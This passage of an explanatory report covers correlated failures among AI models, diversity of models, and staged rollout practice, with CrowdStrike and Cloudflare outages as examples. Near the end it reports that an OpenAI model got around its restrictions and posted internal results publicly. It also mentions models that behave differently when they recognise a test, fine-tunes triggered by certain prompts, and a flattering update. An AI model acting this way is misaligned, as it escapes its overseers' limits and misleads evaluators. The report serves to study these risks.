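*Training on other models' outputs* would pass on mistakes directly. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models spread to GPT-5.5 partly in this way, so a habit can pass from one model to the next within a company. Neither Spiro nor Kim and colleagues tested whether this happens between companies. The effect would be hard to separate from that of overlapping training data, because the public internet also contains text that models wrote.

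Models may make some of the same mistakes even if companies train them on entirely different text. As models improve, they stop making careless mistakes on easy questions, so a larger share of their remaining errors falls on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others and so may attract the more accurate models. This could explain much of the link between accuracy and agreement.

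### Shared suppliers beneath different brands

Products can also fail together because they depend on the same supplier. *The AI resilience challenge*, a report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026, distinguishes concentration risk from correlation risk, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). Concentration risk arises when many organisations depend on one model, cloud service or other supplier, so a single breakdown affects them all. Correlation risk arises when separate systems keep running but make similar bad decisions because they have similar data, assumptions or decision logic.

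A backup is much less useful if it shares a supplier with the main agent, and the firm using them may not know that it does. Suppose a firm has a main agent and a backup from another company, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. But if half of each agent's downtime comes from a cloud service that both companies use, both are down about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. The firm can't discover this from each agent's separate reliability figure, and the same is true of two copies that check the same code.

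The researchers' example of a shared dependency is the 2024 global IT outage, in which a faulty update to cybersecurity software disabled about 8.5 million devices. Cueto (2026) notes in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* that the update had nothing to do with AI, but it was a single edit that reached users across many industries. Other insurers are also concerned about reliance on a few cloud and AI providers, which Swiss Re's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) lists as a source of systemic risk.

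Insurers care how independent models are because a fault in a widely used model could produce many claims at once. The researchers suggest watching for higher premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions as early signs that AI risks are becoming hard to manage. Those signs were not yet strong in August 2026, when Reuters reported that insurers including QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies applied to AI, according to Cueto.

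*AI Resilience* (2026), the University of St. Gallen's announcement of the report, warns that failures could spread across entire industries. The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. The warning is these experts' judgement rather than an estimate from data. The report identifies ways that failures could spread but doesn't measure how often they do.

They advise tracing dependencies beyond direct suppliers and testing whether important work can continue when an AI system fails. Tracing suppliers helps with concentration risk, since a firm can ask each vendor which model and cloud service it uses. Correlation risk is harder to find this way, because two vendors can use different suppliers and still sell models that make the same mistakes.

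Comparing two models' answers can show how independent they are. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on the same 22% or so of HELM questions, roughly 3,100 in all. They chose the same wrong option on all but about four of these. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A customer who had bought one to check the other would have gained almost nothing, and could have found this out by giving both the same few hundred questions.

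## Does deliberate diversity reduce systemic risk?

Engineers of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants worried about shared mistakes long before anyone used one language model to check another. One method they developed was N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs every version and uses the majority's answer. This works well only if different teams make different mistakes. Experiments since the 1980s have measured how often that happens, and in 2026 researchers repeated the best-known one with AI agents.

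### Twenty-seven versions of one program

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for part of a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

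The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs. The published statistics imply that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

Choosing programs from different universities would not have prevented shared failures. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all 323 too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

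Many shared mistakes came from the geometry. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, partly because the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, notes that the launch program joins many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition has no visible effect when another is true. Unrelated errors in two programs therefore tend to become visible on the same inputs. Bishop suggests that the launch program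 could be close to a worst case in this respect.

Later experiments were more encouraging, but their results varied. In a NASA experiment, groups of three programs failed about a quarter as often as single programs on average. In a flight-control experiment with a better specification and more testing, groups of three failed about a thirteenth as often. Bishop reports that shared faults in the early experiments came mainly from incomplete or ambiguous specifications. A system prompt plays a similar role for agents, so models from different companies may misread the same vague instruction in the same way.

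### The mathematics of shared difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why teams that never communicate still produce programs that fail together. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

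P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate, so E[θ]² is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. A variance can't be negative, so two programs from the same population of programmers will, on average, fail together at least as often as independent programs would. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

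Suppose θ is 0.001 on 90% of inputs and 0.1 on the other 10%. The average failure rate is 0.0109, and independence predicts that both programs fail on 0.0109² = 0.012% of inputs. The actual figure is

0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.100%

This is about eight times as high, although the pairwise correlation ρ is only about 0.08.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that use different methods, so that an input may be hard for one method and easy for the other. If the methods are A and B, the chance that both programs fail is

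E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If each method in the example has its own set of hard inputs, making up 10% of the total, the chance that both programs fail depends on how much the two sets overlap, as the table shows.

| Share of one method's hard inputs that are also hard for the other | Joint failure compared with the independent rate |
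|---|---|
| All | 8.4 times |
| Half | 4.3 times |
| A tenth | The same |
| None | 0.175 times |

Two programs written with different methods that have no hard inputs in common therefore fail together about 48 times less often than two programs written with the same method. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, most of this advantage disappears.

Negative correlation has occurred in practice. Bishop describes two programs for a nuclear protection system in which a fault in one always produced a 1 and a fault in the other always produced a 0, so at least one of them was always right.

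It is hard to prove that two very reliable systems fail independently. If each fails once in 100,000 uses, independence predicts one joint failure in ten billion, and no company can run enough tests to check that. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments therefore cannot justify assuming independence for software that lives depend on. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that diversity makes software more reliable, but no agreement on how much.

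### Mixed teams of AI models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

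Changing the agent system made only a modest difference. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% from different systems. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents, in all three languages, instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger.

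Majority voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131. But one program's 10,469 failures were more than half of the individual programs' total, and discarding it would have reduced the average for individual programs to 173. Voting did protect against choosing a very bad program by accident, since the worst group of three failed on only 419 inputs. Twenty-seven programs had no failures, so a company that could identify one of them would not have needed to vote.

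Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested which differences matter most. They used 12 models, five programming languages and three prompting styles to write programs for 224 problems from coding contests. One style asked the model to reason step by step, and another asked for an unconventional solution. They then simulated majority votes among three programs and measured

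(reliability with voting − average reliability of the members) / (reliability expected with independent failures − average reliability of the members)

If the members solve 88% of problems on average and independent failures would allow a vote to solve 98%, a score of 0.44 means that the vote solves 92.4%.

| What the three programs have in common or vary | All the same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
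| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting style | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped by far the most, while asking for unconventional solutions hardly changed which tests the programs failed. The rows for groups with the same prompt or language also understate the problem for a company with a single model, because those groups could still contain different models. With five programs, same-model groups achieved only 0.24 of the possible gain, less than with three.

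The gain also depended on which models were paired. Combining GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. One pair of weaker models did worse with five-way voting than its members did on average. Even the most reliable pair solved only 97% of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. These models were well behind the best of 2026, and stronger ones might fail on different problems. The result is still a reason to compare a mixed team with its best member as well as with a team of identical models.

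Instead of taking a majority vote, a system can stop whenever its versions disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. Bishop calculates that if each version has a 50% chance of being free of faults, a majority of three will be fault-free 50% of the time. A pair will have at least one fault-free version 75% of the time, so a pair that stops on any disagreement is less likely to let an error through. It will also stop unnecessarily more often, which a railway can usually tolerate better than an aircraft can.

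In either arrangement, the members should answer before seeing one another's answers. Reid and colleagues warn of "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors and reach a false consensus. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that a person who reads a model's verdict before forming a view is likewise no longer an independent check on it.

### Agents that all sell at once

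In these experiments, a failure is a wrong answer. Agents can also cause harm by all taking the same reasonable action, like the drivers who all avoided the recommended road. Kohli simulated this danger with AI wealth advisers, using 33 years of share prices from 20 large American companies.

In the simulation, each client has an agent that forms a view of which shares will do well, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. An agent's view has three parts: one common to all AI providers, one common to agents from the same provider, and one specific to the client. The average correlation between two agents' views is

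(1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H]

Here h is the share of the variation that is specific to the client, and c is the share of the rest that all providers have in common. H, a measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares, so it is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal providers. Kohli sets h = 0.4, c = 0.48 and H = 0.66. The value of H is high because one provider had 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide in September 2026. The correlation is then 0.49, which limits the effective number of advisers to 1/0.49, or about 2.0. With ten equal providers, the limit would rise only to about 3.1, because the variation common to all providers would remain.

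The risk checks follow separate rules. Half the agents reduce a client's shareholdings when the portfolio becomes too volatile, and 30% halve them when the portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak. These rules protect each client, but volatility rises for everyone at about the same time. The agents' sales push prices down further, which can make other agents sell.

Kohli measured how far the agents' own trades moved the whole market over five days. The "tail liquidation" is the fall that was exceeded only 1% of the time. It was about 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. The table shows how several changes affected it.

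| Change | Effect on tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No clear change |
| Random noise in each agent's views | Up to 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A circuit breaker that limits the agents' total trading once it becomes very heavy | 35% smaller |
| Different risk rules for different agents | 52% smaller |
| The last three changes together | 63% smaller |

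The combined measures had no measurable cost to clients on average. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the agents deepened it by 8.6 percentage points without the measures and by 2.5 points with them. Random noise left clients worse off because the agents kept changing their decisions, which multiplied their trading.

The best remedy depended on which rule caused the selling. When every agent sold in response to volatility, varying the rules cut tail liquidation by 65% and slower trading cut it by 19%. When every agent sold in response to losses, slower trading cut it by 34%, while varying the rules had no clear effect. The volatility rules respond to a signal that all agents see at once, whereas the loss rules already take effect at different times because clients hold different portfolios.

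### Why more providers did not help

An agent that favors one company's shares usually sells another's to buy them. Agents with similar views therefore move money between companies, but the whole market falls only if agents sell shares in general. In Kohli's simulation, the risk rules cause that general selling.

This result depends on Kohli's choice to assign the risk rules without regard to provider, which meant that adding providers could not make the rules more varied. In practice, each provider's model might choose or recommend its own rules, in which case adding providers could also make selling more varied. The agents also follow fixed equations instead of running on language models, and the simulation has no strategic investors who buy when prices fall too far.

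Kohli assumed that each extra sale moves the price by less than the one before, so crowded trades in individual shares partly cushion a general sell-off. Concentration still had no clear effect when price changes were instead proportional to sales. Together, the three measures reduced tail liquidation by 59–70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions Kohli tried.

Provider concentration mattered much more when a single provider had a fault. Kohli gave one provider's agents a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days. Prices fell by 1.05% when that provider served about 80% of agents, by 0.67% when it served 40%, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false view reached every provider, prices fell by about 1.2% regardless of the number of providers. A bad edit by one developer resembles the single-provider fault, so using several providers would limit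 the damage, but it would do much less against a false news story that every model believes.

Kohli also concludes that a variety of models reduces crowding in individual shares. But in the simulation, more providers reduced the price distortions caused by crowding by at most about 5%, while more personal advice reduced them by up to 15%.

### A shared threshold on the German power grid

A similar problem arose with solar panels in Germany. The European grid runs at 50 hertz, and its frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use. German rules used to require small solar installations to disconnect at 50.2 hertz. This was sensible for a single installation and harmless while there were few. But as solar power grew, these installations could together supply much more than the 3,000 megawatts that the grid keeps ready to replace a sudden loss. On a sunny day, a slight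 excess of power could have made them all disconnect at once and caused a dangerous shortage.

Germany's System Stability Ordinance of 2012 required retrofits to more than 300,000 larger solar installations. Some inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, now reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, and others disconnect at different frequencies above 50.2 hertz. If installations supplying 9,000 megawatts were divided evenly among 12 cut-off frequencies, reaching the lowest one would disconnect only 750 megawatts. That would lower the frequency and might prevent further disconnections.

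All the manufacturers followed the same rule, so buying inverters from more of them would not have solved this. This supports Kohli's general point that when the danger comes from simultaneous action, varying the trigger is more useful than varying the supplier. The grid case is also better evidence than a simulation that such a repair is practical, although the retrofit took years of work at individual sites. A company that controls all its agents centrally could send them different thresholds in a single edit.

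### Training models to make different mistakes

A developer might hope to get diversity more easily by training the same kind of model several times. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) investigates when this can work. It considers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and asks how to train several accurate models on one dataset so that they rarely all fail the same person.

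Whether deliberate diversity helps depends on why a model makes a mistake. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. If chance alone leads 20% of training runs to produce a model that wrongly rejects a particular applicant, five independently trained models will all reject that applicant only 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of a joint mistake falls exponentially with the number of runs if the training method is "replicable", meaning that with the same random choices it usually produces the same model even from a different sample of data.

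More runs don't help if the mistake comes from the data. Suppose a group of creditworthy applicants makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population, and a bank trains on 1,000 records. The chance that none of these records comes from the group is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%

In that case, every model trained on the dataset may reject the whole group. Reducing the chance of this to 1% takes about 4,600 records. More generally, Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems the amount of data required grows with log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance that every model fails the same person.

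Dividing the data doesn't avoid this limit. If the bank splits 4,600 records among four models, the chance that none of them is trained on anyone from the group is still 1%. But each model has a 32% chance of having no one from the group in its training data, compared with 1% for a single model trained on all the records. Cohen and colleagues note that splitting can reduce joint mistakes averaged over everyone. But it may make the individual models worse for rare groups.

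These theorems concern much simpler models than those behind AI agents, but the distinction between chance and missing data still applies. It suggests that fine-tuning five copies on the same examples will do little to make up for what those examples leave out.

### Which kinds of diversity help most?

The ranking of kinds of diversity depends on whether the danger is that copies share a wrong answer or that they act at the same time. The table starts with the kinds that do least to prevent shared wrong answers.

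| What varies | What remains shared | Effect on shared wrong answers | Effect on simultaneous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Weights, information and rules | Probably small | Uncertain |
| Prompt | Weights and information | Small in coding tests | Can be large, in either direction |
| Thresholds | Weights and information | Little, unless the answer depends on a cut-off | Large |
| Weights, retrained on the same data | Gaps and errors in the data | Helps with mistakes due to chance in training | Untested |
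| Provider | Much public training data, and often the task's instructions | Moderate | None in Kohli's simulation, except for a fault in one provider |
| Information | Weights, and often rules | Large if the original information was wrong or incomplete | Can be large |

Persona comes first because it is only text in the prompt, and even direct requests for unconventional code had little effect on which tests the programs failed. This placement is an inference, since none of the coding experiments tested personas directly. Prompts can matter much more when several choices are equally good. In the two-road experiment, journeys were shorter when agents received different messages than when they all received the same warning.

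Adding new information takes priority over adding another provider's model because no model can reliably correct an error in a document without evidence of the error. But if the document is correct and one model misreads it, another provider's model is the better remedy.

Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can share: training data, model ancestry, training and safety procedures, tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Using a different vendor changes the training procedures and sometimes the ancestry, but may leave the other four unchanged. Changing the method of checking can achieve more. For example, there is no reason to expect a program that detects memory errors to make the same mistakes about code as a language model. Using such a program resembles Littlewood and Miller's case of different methods, but it covers only the kinds of error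 that its designers anticipated.

Ghanem proposes a test for a checker. A company plants known flaws in code and measures what share the checker misses, then measures the share it misses among flaws that the company's own coding agent produced. If the checker misses 10% of the planted flaws and 30% of the agent's, it fails three times as often on the errors it is meant to catch. The company should repeat the test after every edit to the checker or the agent, since the old result may no longer apply.

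### The costs of diversity

A diverse set of models may have to include weaker ones. Suppose the best available model fails on 2% of tasks, and the company adds two others and follows the majority. Even if all three fail independently, the majority vote fails more often than the best model alone when the other two each fail on more than 12.5% of tasks. If they each fail on 15%, the vote fails on 2.8%. Correlated failures make the vote fail even more often.

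Each additional model can have its own flaws. If five models each have a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw, the chance that at least one does is 23%. If each model serves a fifth of the customers, the expected share of customers exposed to a flaw is still 5%. Diversity therefore helps if the main danger is that everyone fails together, but makes things worse if a single leak of a secret key would be a disaster.

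Several versions are also harder to manage than one. In one NASA experiment that Bishop reviews, each team asked an average of 150 questions about the specification, and every answer that revealed a general problem had to go to all the teams. Different symptoms can also have the same cause. Nogueira and colleagues examined 34 faulty programs for one problem and found 16 patterns of failure, most of which came from the same mistaken approach. An engineer who saw only the test results might have looked for 16 separate faults.

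Repairs can gradually remove the diversity that a company has paid for. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how making each version more reliable can conflict with keeping the versions different. If engineers test every version on the same inputs and repair whatever fails, the only faults left will be ones that those inputs don't trigger. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of 200 acceptance tests partly for this reason. Companies could also test each version of their agents on different inputs, although this would make the versions harder to compare.

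Diversity also means customers receive different service. If a company assigns a fifth of its customers to a model that completes 85% of tasks while the others get one that completes 92%, the first group bears most of the burden of protecting the whole population. Varying the risk rules has a similar but less obvious effect. Two clients with the same savings and the same tolerance for risk could have different limits, so that one sells just before prices recover and the other doesn't. Kohli found almost no change in average client welfare from varied rules, but the average doesn't show how much individual clients gained or lost. A company could keep the limits within a range it considers suitable for any of these clients, but a narrower range would spread out the selling less.

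## How should an edit be rolled out?

In a staged rollout, a company gives an edit to a small share of copies, checks the results and then extends it. The old and new versions run side by side for a few days or weeks, and if the edit is faulty, only the edited copies fail together. Because the difference is temporary, the company doesn't have to maintain every version permanently or keep giving some customers worse service than others.

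The edit described earlier causes about 200 serious faults a day when everyone receives it. If only 1% of conversations get the edit, the company should expect two faults a day, and the chance of seeing at least one within two days is about 98%. Starting with a small share of conversations helps only if somebody recognises the fault and can halt the rollout.

### Testing before anyone receives the edit

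*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides a release into four states. An edit starts as a frozen candidate and then has to pass an audit. Next, some copies run it in a trial called a canary, with limits on their traffic, permissions or workload. It becomes the standard version only if it meets criteria that the company set in advance. Nobody may alter the candidate during the canary, not even the agent itself, because the audit would then no longer apply to the version that is running.

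The audit should cover each model that will run the edit. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared how several versions of Claude handled the same programming prompts. Results were mostly stable across versions for database and login functions but varied for tasks involving structured data. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, and Sonnet 4.5 returned errors too early. The comparison was small and manual, and chance may explain some of the differences. Anthropic committed in April 2026 to evaluating every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and to adding waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the agent less capable.

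Questions that testers invent may not resemble what users ask. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes testing a candidate model on real conversations instead. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's reply and has the candidate write a new one. It then counts how often the new replies show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15. Some errors were roughly ten times larger.

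This method also makes it harder for a model to behave well only because it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional evaluations. But OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a product that handles ten million messages a day, a fault at that rate would occur 50 times a day.

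### From the first group to everyone

For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a canary of 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, with an immediate rollback if fewer replies meet the requirements or user satisfaction falls. There is little evidence for any particular numbers. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) calls such fixed choices "operational folklore" and instead varies the trial length and rollback margin in its experiments.

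Companies often release an edit to their own staff first. OpenAI has separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks exposed failures that tests had missed. After the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Staff and volunteers can find obvious faults, but they use a product differently from most customers, so a company needs a random sample of users to measure the edit's average effect.

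An agent that can change records or start other processes may need a more cautious canary. In "shadow mode", the edited copy works on real tasks, but the system records the copy's proposed actions instead of carrying them out. The company can also require a person to approve each action.

Between stages, the company waits for problems to emerge. It should compare the edited copies with unedited ones over the same days, because the mix of tasks changes over time. If it compared this week with last week, it could blame the edit for failures caused by a reporting deadline. Keeping perhaps 2% of customers on the old version for some weeks after the full release extends the comparison and can reveal a gradual decline. But those customers miss any improvement during that time, and they still need security fixes.

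Automatic reversal restores the old version when a measurement crosses a limit. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a company checks a harmless edit five times at even intervals, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 14%. The company can require stronger evidence at each check, but will then notice real declines later. It may make sense to reverse an edit after a single serious failure but wait for more data if the average success rate seems to fall.

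Restoring the old version doesn't undo what agents have already done. OpenAI told its long-task model to post the results of one experiment only on an internal chat system. The model got around its restrictions and posted them to a public contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method. Several later record entries cite the submission, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

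### Two companies that updated everyone at once

CrowdStrike released new versions of its security software, called a sensor, to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released files of detection rules without these stages so that it could respond quickly to new threats. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a rules file released at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't restore computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

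The underlying fault was almost five months old. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of rule was defined to take 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. In testing and in the first four releases, the rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never read it. One of the July rules required a particular value, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read the missing input.

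A staged rollout would have been very effective here because the failure was quick, obvious and common. Customers who stayed a version behind weren't protected if their version had the flaw, because the new file went to all versions at once. CrowdStrike now releases rules files to a canary group first, then to wider groups, with a waiting period after each. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files. The sensor now checks the number of inputs before reading them, which would have prevented this crash even without a staged rollout.

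Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors. Every few minutes, it sent a new data file for its bot detector to all its machines. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of this file. The larger file exceeded a limit in the traffic software, which then failed. Customers began seeing errors at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic didn't recover until 14:30 (Cloudflare, 2025).

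Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually. But the file went everywhere at once, and whether it was good or bad depended on which part of the database had produced it. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Staging the database change without staging the file gave customers no protection and made the fault harder to diagnose.

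A second outage followed on 5 December. Cloudflare was gradually rolling out protection against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that updated every server within seconds. This triggered an old bug, and sites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

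During both outages, Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one. In November, the new version returned errors, while the old one kept carrying traffic but gave every visitor the same useless bot score. In December, only the old version failed. Running two versions limited the damage both times, though Cloudflare hadn't planned it as a safeguard.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concluded that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary". By spring 2026, Cloudflare was introducing most settings changes gradually and automatically reversing them if a measure of the network's health got worse. Where possible, software that receives an unreadable file now continues with the last good one. Some services also run as separate copies for different groups of customers. Free customers get changes first, so they bear more of the risk than paying customers.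 Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

### How large must a trial be?

Crashes are easy to notice, but a bad edit to an agent may only make some replies a little worse. The company then has to distinguish the edit's effect from chance variation.

A rare, serious failure may not appear even in thousands of sessions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent sessions all go well is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n sessions without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. After 10,000 such sessions, the limit is 0.03%, so with ten million conversations a day there could still be up to 3,000 failures daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million sessions without a failure.

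Detecting a fall in the success rate from p₁ to p₂ requires approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks in each group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 70% to 67%, n is about 3,800. With half as many tasks, the company would miss the fall about half the time. A fall to 60% takes only about 350 tasks per group to detect, while a fall to 69% takes about 33,000.

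A small first group limits the damage from a bad edit, but faults take longer to find. Suppose a company handles 1,000 tasks a day and wants to test the edited agent on 3,800 of them. Using it for 5% of each day's tasks will take 76 days. Using it for half will take about eight days but put ten times as many tasks at risk each day. A small company may have to accept that its first group will reveal only severe faults.

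Tasks from the same customer tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the number of tasks required. If every customer contributes m tasks, that number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks from the same customer. With 20 tasks per customer and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the company needs about 11,000 tasks from 550 customers in each group instead of 3,800 independent tasks.

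The effect can be greater for rare faults. Suppose 10,000 sessions without a failure come from 50 customers, and a fault affects either all of a customer's sessions or none. The trial then contains 50 independent observations, so it can rule out only faults that affect more than about 6% of customers.

### When a successful small trial is misleading

A larger sample doesn't help if the edit's effect changes as more copies receive it. In the two-road experiment, for example, a trial on a quarter of the agents would have led a company to approve the warning that jammed one road when every agent received it.

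Comparing the edited and unedited agents within a trial can be even more misleading. The table shows their average journeys if 4% of warned agents and 70% of unwarned agents chose the road that had been less crowded the day before, roughly as Ezaki and colleagues observed.

| Share of agents warned | Warned agents | Other agents | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 minutes | 66 minutes | 66 minutes |
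| 25% | 57 minutes | 61 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 50% | 70 minutes | 56 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 100% | 94 minutes | – | 94 minutes |

These are calculations from average habits, and the real journeys in mixed groups were somewhat longer. In the calculations, the warning looks best in the smallest trial, where it appears to save 20 minutes, because the few warned agents can use a road that most others avoid. The advantage disappears at about 30% and then reverses. A company whose agents share a limited resource should therefore pause at several stages, including one above half, and measure the average for everyone as well as the difference between groups.

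It can also give the edit to all agents in some cities or marketplaces and to none in others. Each trial city then shows what full release would do there. But the number of independent observations is closer to the number of cities than to the number of agents, so a trial in three cities leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the edit's effects don't persist after it is switched off, it can instead be switched on and off for everyone on randomly chosen days.

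The company could look for problems in simulated populations before any of these trials. It would run many copies in a shared environment and give the edit to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of them. The main two-road experiment took 118,000 model decisions, a manageable number for a company that handles millions of conversations a day. Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing whole populations this way and reporting who ends up worse off.

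OpenAI's replay method could supply realistic tasks for such a simulation, although OpenAI currently uses it on one reply at a time. To test coding agents, OpenAI also had a language model simulate their tools, since repeating old actions on live systems could be dangerous. When the model had enough information about the original task, a detector could hardly distinguish simulated sessions from real ones.

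A simulation can have realistic tasks but an unrealistic population. When people shared the roads with agents, many took the road the agents avoided, so a simulation without people would have exaggerated the harm. Simulations are therefore more useful for finding edits that might become harmful at scale than for predicting how much harm those edits would do.

### Rare triggers, delayed harm and overlapping edits

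A staged rollout can also miss a harm if the conditions that cause it don't occur during the rollout. CrowdStrike's faulty template worked in four releases over several weeks, and the company lists those successes among its reasons for trusting the July file. But they were weak evidence, because none of the earlier rules used the 21st input, which triggered the July failure.

An edit to an agent can similarly leave a fault that a later edit triggers. Some fine-tuned models behave badly only when the system prompt resembles their training data. A company could see nothing wrong in a canary of the fine-tune, then see the bad behaviour months later in a canary of a new prompt. It would probably blame the prompt and withdraw it, leaving the fault in the weights.

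Harm that appears late takes a longer comparison to detect. Suppose an edited accounting agent puts some expenses in the wrong category, and nobody checks the categories until the end of the quarter. A 48-hour canary would show no decline. The company could ask an accountant to review a random sample of the work immediately, or keep some customers on the old version until the quarter ends. The review is quicker, but it works only if the accountant knows what kind of mistake to look for.

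Overlapping rollouts create combinations of edits that hardly any copy has run. If three edits each reach a randomly chosen 10% of sessions, only 0.1% of sessions get all three, or about 1,000 in a million. Even if none of those sessions fails, the company can conclude only that the combination's failure rate is below about 0.3%. Every session will have this combination once all three rollouts are complete.

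One solution is to test the final combination of edits separately, as a new candidate. Releasing one edit at a time would be simpler but slow for a company that makes many changes. Cloudflare deployed changes to a single system more than 50 times in one week, often starting a new release before the previous one had finished. The first two of Anthropic's three faults in Claude Code also overlapped, which made them harder to tell apart.

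### When speed should win

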